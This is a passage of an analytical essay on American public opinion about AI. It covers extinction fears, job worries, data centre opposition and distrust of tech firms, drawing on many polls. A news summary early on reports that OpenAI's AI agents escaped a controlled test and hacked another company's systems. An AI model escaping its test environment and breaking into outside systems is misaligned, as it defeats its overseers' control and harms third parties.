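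The questions differ in ways that favour the internet. Pew asked in 1999 about a change that had already happened, while many questions about AI ask people to predict the next decade or two, and it is easier to fear something that hasn't arrived. The public was also unusually optimistic at the time. Later that year, Pew Research Center (1999) found that almost all Americans expected life to get better for themselves and their families.

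But people did not feel that way about every technology. In the same spring survey, 87% thought the computer had been a change for the better, but only 48% thought so of nuclear energy, and 30% called it a change for the worse. In polls that force a choice, AI now gets worse ratings than nuclear energy did then.

Half of American adults have now found a use for chatbots, which weakens the explanation that people welcomed the internet because they could see what it was for, as with email, which 71% approved of, but can't see the benefits of AI. The age pattern has also reversed. According to Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters*, 75% of people under 50 thought the internet was a change for the better in 1999, compared with 51% of those aged 65 and over. Today the youngest adults are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

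Public opinion of the internet also declined later, when few people could have doubted its usefulness. Campus Technology's *People with More Education Have a More Positive View of the Internet* (2018) reports that the share of online adults who thought the internet had been mostly good for society fell from 76% in 2014 to 70% in 2018. Among those aged 65 and over, it fell from 78% to 64%.

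## How much fear of catastrophe contributes

Unlike the engineers who built the internet, some of the people who build AI warn that their technology might kill everyone. If public hostility to AI comes from unclear everyday benefits, these warnings should have little to do with it. In that case, either the fear of catastrophe is weak, people seldom bring it up themselves, or it doesn't affect whether they like the technology.

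September 2026 was a good time to test whether fear of catastrophe drives hostility to AI, because warnings about the technology were prominent in the news. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). Then Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, his warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Dario Amodei called for American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's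 Sam Altman backed him.

Several pollsters interviewed people that same month. If fear of catastrophe drives hostility to AI, their results ought to show it.

### What people agree to when asked

In the poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. But because the question was about what AI "could potentially" do, someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred, a tenth of Hubinger's figure, could reasonably be very concerned.

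Other pollsters have asked about more extreme outcomes. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September poll by Politico that asked more than 2,000 adults how likely destruction was. YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any technology, not only AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely.

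| Survey | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Landymore) | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
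| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 (Landymore) | "Almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity | 17% |

The share falls from nearly three-quarters to about one in six as the statement gets firmer. The comparison is rough, because The Argument's interviews came before the September warnings and some of YouGov's respondents may have had nuclear weapons in mind. Still, most Americans seem to think AI could destroy humanity, and perhaps a quarter expect it to. Although this fear is not rare, Landymore's word "terrified" is too strong for people who ticked "moderate".

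It is harder to say how many people fear the AI itself. Quinnipiac University asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll supports that, but some of the 52% may also have been thinking of a catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. The 33% also doesn't show how many people worry about autonomous AI more than anything else, because the question offered only two fears. Someone mainly worried about losing a job could choose only between those two.

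Two more polls from the same weeks don't measure fear of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harm is much broader than extinction, and a respondent might picture a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice. CBS News also found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, concerned about jobs, and more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

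The other poll comes from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, which surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People could want human control because they fear a takeover, but they could equally want a human to decide who gets a loan.

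Newspaper headlines blur these differences further. The Reuters/Ipsos poll behind Lange's article found that 73% worry AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society", which the headline changed to "disaster". Quinnipiac's figure is also 73%, but the two don't confirm each other, because a person who expects mass unemployment could answer yes to the Reuters question and no to Quinnipiac's.

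### What people bring up themselves

Agreeing with a pollster's statement takes little effort, so salience, or how readily a concern comes to mind, is a better guide to what shapes someone's opinion from day to day. Fear of catastrophe looks much weaker when measured by salience than by agreement.

In the survey that Jain reports, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, so only about 2% did both, or around 7% of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% listed AI. The published shares are rounded and the group that did both is tiny, so the gap between 7% and 5% could easily be due to rounding or chance. Voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity seem barely more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

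Jain explains this strange result by saying that these voters "don't care", but there are other possible explanations. Voters may care about extinction and still not rank it among their top two issues when the list also includes food prices and health care. They may also leave it out because they don't think a politician could prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, comes close to this view in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). He told the Associated Press that people relate to the film "Terminator", in which robots kill everybody, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

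Theusch, though, said his first worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he described self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Ortutay and Sanders also quote a teacher in Utah who uses AI to write assignments and worries about its effects on children, and a retirement-age woman in New Mexico who thinks it could make people lazy and cost them personal connections. Three people are too few to represent the country, and reporters choose whom to quote. But these interviews took place weeks after the loudest warnings yet, and nobody quoted put extinction first.

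Pew has better evidence because it asked a large random sample to answer in their own words. In its 2025 survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks for society as high, and Pew asked them why. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that AI would weaken people's skills and connections with each other. Fewer than 27% can therefore have named loss of control or extinction, which is at most about 15% of all adults, even though the question used the word "risk".

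Few people thought of robots or science fiction when Pew asked in February what kind of AI first came to mind. Americans evidently know the story about machines that turn on their makers, but it isn't what most of them think of when AI comes up.

All of these measures except the handful of interviews predate September. Lange reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so catastrophe may well come to mind more easily now than it did in the spring. To find out, Pew or someone else would have to ask the open-ended question again.

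When YouGov asked people to rate several fears on the same scale, 41% were concerned that a technology will end the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. Far more were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84%), privacy (83%), children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%). Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned about extinction, nearly the same as everyone else. The public seems to take extinction seriously as a possibility but to worry about it less than about things that have already happened to them or their children.

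### Whether opinion worsened as the warnings grew

If fear of catastrophe causes hostility to AI, hostility should have risen when the warnings did. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March, before the summer's incident and the September warnings, and again in September, just after the most intense month of talk about extinction so far. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives barely changed, going from 55% to 53%, and the share who expected more good stayed at 34%.

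Sampling error could hide a small rise. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, the difference between two results has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so an observed fall of 2 points could reflect anything from a true fall of about 6 points to a true rise of about 2. The polls therefore can't rule out an effect from the warnings, but a large effect on this question would be surprising unless something else pushed opinion the other way at the same time.

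Other developments may have improved opinion of AI. More people started using chatbots during 2026, and useful experience with them seems to improve opinion slightly. Good news about AI in medicine or mathematics could have had the same effect. Two polls taken six months apart show only the combined effect of everything that happened between them, so nobody can use them to isolate one cause.

The question is also a poor measure of this fear because it is about people's day-to-day lives, and extinction is not a day-to-day harm. Someone could become convinced in September that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 and still expect it to help with everyday tasks such as shopping until then. We would expect the warnings to have a clearer effect on answers to a question about society.

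Reuters/Ipsos has asked such a question since March. In the poll Lange reports, which ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. Only 11% called its impact positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. The catastrophe explanation predicts a rise, but this one could be noise, because the margin of error is about 3 points for each poll and about 4 for the change between them.

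If the 3-point rise since August is real and the warnings caused all of it, they turned only a small share of their audience against AI. Since 69% of respondents had followed the news about the slowdown, that share would be about 4 in every 100 (3 ÷ 0.69). A shift of that size would matter if it happened every month, but it explains little of why 39% of Americans are negative about AI's effect on society, because 36% already were in August. The small effect is also hard to blame on a lack of people left to persuade, since half the sample had no firm view.

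Evidence from before September suggests that hostility has other causes as well. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years, then cooled by May (Gallup, 2026). Warnings of extinction had circulated throughout those two years. The cooling was sharpest among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's overall impact, how businesses use it and its effect on jobs. By August, before Coxon resigned, 30% of Americans said AI made them angry, up from 19% in late 2024, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

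Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables). Warnings about extinction then grew louder, but the daily-life figure stayed flat. This is weak evidence that worries about jobs change opinion and warnings about extinction don't, because it rests on one rise and one flat stretch, AI company leaders were already giving warnings during the first period, and whatever raised one share in 2025 may have raised the other.

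A panel survey would be a much better test. The one behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) has already questioned mostly the same people in the spring and the summer. A third round this winter, with a question about whether people had seen the September warnings, could show whether those who saw them changed their minds more than those who did not. Even then, people who saw the warnings might differ from the rest in other ways.

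### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of extinction warnings object instead that stories about rogue superintelligence distract the public from harms AI is doing now, such as biased decisions and false information. If they are right, these stories might protect AI companies by drawing attention away from harms the companies could be held accountable for today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their predictions in advance. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks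 concerned them.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, so the hypothesis that such headlines distract from immediate harms failed. Overall, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, which agrees with YouGov's ratings.

If reading about extinction adds a worry and takes none away, a person who reads enough of it ends up with more reasons to dislike AI, which is roughly what people who blame doom talk believe. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about particular risks, and someone's overall opinion of AI can stay the same while one worry grows. Reading headlines in a survey is also weak exposure compared with months of news. An experiment on hostility would need to end with a question like Gallup's, on whether AI does more harm than good.

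Their result rules out one explanation for the flat Quinnipiac figure, that the September warnings raised fear of extinction but lowered concern about jobs and misinformation, leaving the total unchanged. In the experiments, at least, people did not trade one worry for another.

### Whether doom talk turned the public against AI

Jensen Huang has made the best-known complaint that talk of catastrophe turns the public against AI, saying that a "doomer narrative" has done "a lot of damage." Amodei instead blames an older crisis of trust. Both men sell AI technology, and neither has offered data that favors his explanation over the other's.

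Part of Huang's complaint is about investment, which polls can't test. Applied to public opinion, his complaint is that people came to dislike AI because they heard it might kill them.

People have certainly heard AI leaders' warnings, and most believe the speakers. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt (Landymore). The warnings could therefore contribute to public hostility, if the people who believe them are also the ones who dislike AI. The breakdown by party offers evidence on this.

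According to Landymore, the 17% who are almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity are evenly split between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and people who voted for Donald Trump. Among Harris voters, 70% see at least a "moderate" chance, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The parties differ more on the pace of AI development. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats say AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Since the two parties' fears of extinction are so similar, something else must account for much of that 22-point gap.

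The president is the most likely reason that confidence in AI shifted along party lines. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, after Trump had taken office and backed fast development, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. Republicans' confidence rose even though people in both parties could hear the same warnings from AI companies.

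This comparison is limited because, within each party, the people who fear extinction may still be the most hostile to AI, and none of these polls shows whether they are. In Quinnipiac's poll, everyone who expects more harm than good could also be concerned about human survival. But some people who are concerned still have a favourable view of AI. Since 73% are concerned and 34% expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, at least 7% must fall into both groups, which is at least a fifth of those who expect more good than harm.

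Even a strong link between fear of catastrophe and hostility to AI would not show that the fear causes the hostility, because dislike can also produce fear. In a British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, briefly using ChatGPT for office work made people less afraid for humanity. If a good experience can reduce the fear of extinction, a bad one can presumably increase it. Some people who tell pollsters that AI might end humanity are probably also expressing their dislike of it.

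Axios suggests that the warnings may also do damage because what AI companies say doesn't match what most people see. A typical manager uses AI as a better search engine and to write emails. If that manager hears that AI will soon be vastly more powerful and possibly lethal, they would naturally ask why the companies are racing to build it. On this account, the warnings hurt because the present benefits look small, so unclear benefits and fear of catastrophe are parts of the same complaint.

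Seeing a risk in GM food lowered support far more among Europeans who also saw a benefit than among those who saw none. If opinion about AI works the same way, warnings of catastrophe should reduce support most among people who already find AI useful, and little among people who see no use for it. A pollster could check this by comparing frequent users who followed the September news with those who did not.

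Warnings seem to affect what people want done about AI more clearly than whether they like it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. That total of 77% exceeds the 53% who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least 24% of adults wanted development slowed or stopped without expecting more harm than good for themselves. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

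Support for a complete halt depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that companies should pause rather than continue building powerful AI for its potential benefits. When Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and 55% of Lange's respondents thought a slowdown would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. Many of these people must have reasons besides fear of extinction, since AP-NORC's respondents wanted workers protected about as much as they wanted AI under human control.

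Politicians reacted faster than the public did. By the day after Coxon resigned, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was describing a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest Republican advocates of beating China at AI, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed (Axios). The resignation wasn't the only cause, since Washington was already uneasy about OpenAI's escaped agents. But talk of catastrophe probably hurts AI companies more in Congress than by raising the share of Americans who dislike AI.

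## Expected harms to jobs, bills and neighbourhoods, and distrust of AI companies

Warnings of extinction seem to explain only a little of the public's hostility to AI, while ordinary losses and distrust of the companies seem to explain more. An October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post helps to compare these fears. It asked adults how high the risk was that the growth of AI would cause each of five harms, including extinction and more ordinary harms, and how likely it was to bring each of four benefits. ABC News reported the answers.

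| Harm | See a high risk | Benefit | See a big chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Everyday tasks become easier | 34% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | The US dominates AI technology | 30% |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% | People become more productive | 20% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | Many new jobs appear | 13% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% | | |

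Extinction came last among the harms, 32 points behind jobs. Even so, about as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, the benefit that most people expected. The harms and benefits aren't strictly comparable, though, because someone may call a risk high if the harm would be terrible, even if it is unlikely, while a "big chance" is only about likelihood.

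While 65% of adults saw a high risk to jobs, only 20% saw a big chance of people becoming more productive, so at least 45% saw the first without the second. This is odd, because economists would say that a company that does the same work with fewer people has become more productive. Respondents probably took the productivity question to be about whether AI would help them at work, and many expect it to do the work instead.

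### Fear for jobs

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs since 2024. In June 2026, 71% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. In August 2024, 64% expected fewer. McClain and Park break down both job expectations and general concern about AI by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 |
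|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Adults under 30 had the largest rise in both expected job losses and general concern. People aged 50 to 64 had the smallest rise in expected job losses, and their general concern fell. The other two age groups fell in between, in the same order on both questions. Four groups would have matching rankings by chance about one time in 24, so the match is suggestive, and it supports the expected-harms explanation best among young adults.

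Expected job losses explain concern about AI less well among older people. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses but the most likely to be concerned about AI, so something else must worry them. Across all adults, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points while concern rose by only 1 point.

Other polls disagree about which age group is most pessimistic about jobs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that it was Generation Z. Two months later, a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) found that most people of all ages expected fewer jobs, though young people were somewhat less likely to expect this. CBS News suggests that younger people are more familiar with AI.

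Young adults also face a difficult job market. In Pew Research Center's *Majorities of Americans say key financial milestones are harder* (2026), a May survey of 10,091 adults, 64% said finding a job was harder for young people than it had been for their parents' generation, up from 39% in 2021. A graduate who can't find work may blame AI whether or not it is the reason.

This is one reason for the common reply that fears about jobs have run ahead of actual job losses. McClain and Park cite economists who warn that AI threatens jobs, but also Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who said in June 2026 that he saw no evidence that AI was killing jobs and argued that it was creating them. When Quinnipiac University asked workers in April 2025, they expected AI to cut jobs but not their own, which suggests that they had little direct experience of losses.

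The time that AI saves gives a rough idea of how many jobs it could have eliminated so far. Bick and colleagues estimate that it saved 2.16% of all working hours in early 2026. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, they would have cut about one in 46. This figure leaves out people whom AI has replaced entirely, because the survey asked workers how much time they saved at their jobs. It also assumes that employers used none of the saved time for more work, though many will have.

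The reply is therefore probably right about the present, but it doesn't show that the public is mistaken, because Pew asked about the next 20 years. Today's employment figures do show that most of the fear comes from what people expect, so it is important to know where they got that expectation.

### Companies that predicted job losses

Paul Krugman thinks AI companies are partly responsible for public hostility to AI. His June 2026 essay opens with students booing Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he praised AI in a commencement speech. Krugman gives five causes of the hostility: AI companies predicted terrible consequences, people feel that AI is being forced on them, data centres make its costs visible, technology companies had already lost the public's trust, and people associate AI with the very rich men promoting it.

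Krugman's main example of a prediction is Dario Amodei's 2025 statement to Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks companies promoted such forecasts to impress investors and to frighten other businesses into buying AI before their competitors did. He adds that Amodei and Sam Altman have since tried to soften their forecasts.

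Most Americans already expected AI to reduce jobs before Amodei's forecast. Job loss was among the top reasons for concern about AI as early as 2021, and 64% of Americans expected fewer jobs when Pew asked in August 2024. His forecast can at most have contributed to the 7-point rise since then. It could explain a larger rise in Quinnipiac's polls, where the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points after April 2025, a month before his Axios interview. News of layoffs could have caused the same rise, and the polls can't separate the two.

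Most Americans also don't seem to share Krugman's view of the motive, at least for the warnings of September 2026, which only 26% called a marketing stunt in the Politico poll. That could make such predictions more damaging, because someone who believes a company's forecast of mass unemployment, instead of dismissing it as a sales pitch, learns that the company expects to do harm and is going ahead.

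Krugman's claim about forced use is harder to test because pollsters rarely ask AI users whether they could have refused. He says workers are pressured to use AI because financial markets reward companies for adopting it quickly.

### Why neighbours oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, is the most active form of hostility to AI. Because people can see these buildings, their opposition doesn't depend on a forecast.

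Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71% of respondents opposed building an AI data centre locally. Strong opponents made up 48% of respondents and strong supporters 7%. Gallup used the same wording for nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

The comparison makes some sense, because a nuclear plant supplies electricity while a data centre uses it. According to Fortune (2026), data centres account for about 4.4% of American electricity consumption, up from 1.9% in 2018, and they consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. People who live near a data centre have to put up with its noise, its use of land and its demand on the local grid, but a chatbot works just as well for someone a thousand miles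 away. A town that turns down a data centre therefore gives up only the jobs and taxes it would have brought.

Costs can spread furthest through utility bills. When a utility builds power lines for a large new customer, it may recover the money from everyone it serves. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said the cost of such improvements "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

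In April, Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were about AI itself. Two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, including 55% who mentioned jobs.

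Lordstown, in northeast Ohio, shows how residents can weigh a data centre's benefits against its harms. *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) describes a developer's plan to build a $3.6 billion data centre on 133 acres there. The region has lost 40% of its manufacturing jobs in two decades. The developer promised about 1,600 jobs at the peak of construction and 120 permanent ones, paying more than $84 an hour on average. It also offered $10.8 million for water infrastructure, millions in property taxes and money for a community fund that could pay for an event centre or pickleball court.

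That is one permanent job for every $30 million invested. The council president, Robert Bond, said, "We don't see the advantage tying up large industrial acreage for 120 jobs." Richard Coe, a 78-year-old retiree, told the council that he couldn't afford to "pay a bigger electric bill or bigger water bill". Neither man objected that AI is useless or mentioned a global catastrophe.

Local opposition now regularly stops data center projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's count that community pushback stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae put the lost investment at $64 billion.

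Estimates of the total value of withdrawn or stalled data center projects vary widely. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) gives $271 million since 2024, which must mean billion if a single quarter came to $64 billion. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses public records and financial information and gives more than $260 billion for 2026 alone.

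Data Center Watch, a monitor run by an AI intelligence company, also counts delays, so its figures are higher. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The effect of opposition has therefore not grown every quarter, and it is far from stopping the industry. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that developers are still starting more projects despite the cancellations.

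Opposition to data centres is only a rough guide to opinion of AI. In the October Ipsos poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community, including majorities of Democrats (81%), independents (76%) and Republicans (58%), according to ABC News. But 50% of the same sample said AI was good for them personally, so at least 22% of adults must hold both views. The Annenberg surveys, in which only local opposition rose, also suggest that the two attitudes are distinct.

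Ipsos also found that 66% opposed building new data centres anywhere in the United States, just 6 points fewer than opposed them in their own community, which suggests that people don't mind only about their own neighbourhood. Some opponents may expect higher bills wherever the centres are built, and others may sympathise with the people living nearby. Some must also oppose data centres simply because they already dislike AI. Krugman's claim that data centres add to hostility to AI is plausible, but these polls can't show how much existing hostility to AI adds to opposition to data centres.

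### Distrust that came before chatbots

Krugman's claim that technology companies had lost the public's trust before AI arrived is better supported. In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that these companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country, and 17% said a negative one. By 2019 the figures were 50% and 33%, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. Positive views fell by similar amounts in both parties. Chatbots can't have caused this decline, because ChatGPT came out three years later.

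Krugman blames growing awareness of the harm done by social media, and what he calls the "enshittification" of technology products, meaning that they get worse as their owners try to make more money from them. Both guesses are reasonable, but the trend alone doesn't confirm either.

Technology companies' reputation seems to have worsened since 2019. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 35% had chosen technology companies and 58% the government. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the shift. But the question forces a choice between the two, so some of the shift could come from people worrying less about government.

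Most Americans doubt that the government will keep AI companies in check. *Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact*, a 2026 article about Pew's findings, reports that 59% don't trust companies to develop AI safely and 67% don't expect the government to regulate it meaningfully. In the Ipsos poll, two-thirds said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 49% trusted neither party to handle it.

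Concerned Americans already outnumbered excited ones in 2021, before ChatGPT, as we would expect if distrust made people hostile to AI. But concern didn't jump until 2023. Distrust alone can't explain that jump, because most of the loss of trust had happened by 2019. Distrust may instead have shaped how people reacted to news about AI. People who already thought social media companies had lied to them had reason to expect the worst from a chatbot.

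Krugman's last cause, the link between AI and its rich promoters, fits Democrats' views better than Republicans'. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. The parties differed about half as much on whether AI is bad for society, with 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saying it is. So at least 11% of Republicans think AI is bad for society without seeing a high risk of greater inequality. Their reasons are more likely to include jobs, since majorities in every party, age and income group saw a high risk to jobs.

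### Benefits that people don't see and benefits that go to someone else

Brian Chesky complains that ordinary people have too few AI products they can use. Robert Bond in Lordstown knew what the data centre would bring but thought his village would get too little of it. We can call the first problem unseen benefits and the second unshared benefits.

Both people could truthfully tell a pollster that they see no clear benefit to themselves, so the missing-benefits explanation seems to cover both. But Chesky's remedy, better consumer products, suits only the person who hasn't seen a benefit.

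No pollster seems to have asked people directly which complaint is theirs, but several questions come close.

| Question | Answer | Complaint it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI make people more productive? (ABC News) | 38% see little or no chance | Unseen |
| How beneficial will AI be for you? (Eom and colleagues) | About 32% expect little or no benefit | Unseen |
| Are AI companies trying to make tasks easier for people? (CBS News) | 32% say no | Unseen |
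| Are AI companies trying to replace human workers? (CBS News) | 78% say yes | Unshared |
| Will AI increase economic inequality? (ABC News) | 54% see a high risk | Unshared |

About a third of respondents each time complain that AI's benefits are unseen, and more than half complain that they are unshared. The CBS News questions are the most useful, because the same people answered both. In the May survey, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage. Since 68% said making tasks easier and 78% said replacing workers, at least 46% of adults said both. Similarly, 71% said scientific and medical advances and 78% said giving themselves more power, so at least 49% said both. YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, which is a reason for some caution, but modest errors would not remove overlaps this large.

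Not knowing what AI is for can't explain these people's hostility, because they can name the benefit and think it is one of the companies' aims. But the questions are about aims, and a person may believe that a company is trying to make life easier and still doubt that it will succeed.

*National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) asked more directly who gains. It was conducted in December 2025 for Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies. Asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policies, 49% of respondents chose Big Tech, 7% ordinary consumers and families, and 6% workers. Respondents could choose only one group, and many of their answers will express a view of Trump because the question is about his policies, but the difference is still very large.

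Some people complain in their own words that the gains from AI won't be shared. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked people how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned workers being replaced, jobs being automated or wealth becoming concentrated among owners. One young man assumed that AI would work, but expected "higher profits for capitalists that they are unlikely to share" with the workers who remained.

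Better information should affect the two complaints very differently. Suppose a company advertises that AI lets one support agent handle twice as many customers. Someone who thought AI had no use may think better of it. Someone who worries about who gains will reason that the company can now manage with half its agents. Airbnb's 16% saving on support costs per booking would be good news to the first person but bad news to the second, unless some of the saving reached the staff or the guests.

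Some Americans see local economic benefits from data centres, but more see harm to energy bills and the environment. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026) found that more people thought data centres mostly good for local jobs (25%) than mostly bad (15%), and the same was true of local tax revenue (23% and 12%). But 38% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% mostly good, while 39% thought they were mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good.

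Americans who had heard more about data centres were more negative about them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans who have heard more about data centers are more negative* (2026), 67% of those who had heard a lot thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. They were also more negative about jobs (26% to 16%) and tax revenue (23% to 13%). This doesn't show that information turned them against data centres, since people with one planned nearby have more reason both to read about it and to object. Much of what they read may also have come from opponents. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what a company would expect if it blamed the opposition on ignorance.

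Someone who complains that the benefits of AI aren't shared needs to hear that the arrangement has changed, for example that the developer will pay for the new power lines. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, found that the most appealing approach to building data centres was one that protected consumers from both higher costs and environmental damage. Polling for Climate Power suggests that the source of a data centre's electricity also matters a great deal to voters (*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, 2026). The group campaigns for clean energy and so has an interest in that result, but the Lordstown council would probably recognise the concern.

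Distrust makes even this difficult, because the promise to pay for the power lines comes from the company itself. A binding contract or a law would be more convincing than an advertisement. A medical breakthrough may be easier to believe in because patients would benefit directly, but most Americans already think AI companies are trying to produce one.

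## What happens when people are shown messages about AI's benefits

People who think the gains from AI will go to others want a fairer arrangement, but people who see no gains might only need to hear about them. The missing-benefits explanation therefore predicts that telling people what AI can do will change their minds. This is the easiest of its five predictions to test properly, because researchers can choose who gets the message.

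### How a randomised message test works

A randomised message test assigns people by chance to see a message or no message, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the message.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran such a test in late 2024 on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They wrote three speeches for an imaginary politician. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs from AI and automation, and promised to promote them. The pessimistic speech predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain and combined the other two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

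In the control group of 3,304 people, 64% said yes. Among the 2,773 who read the optimistic speech, the share was 2.6 points lower:

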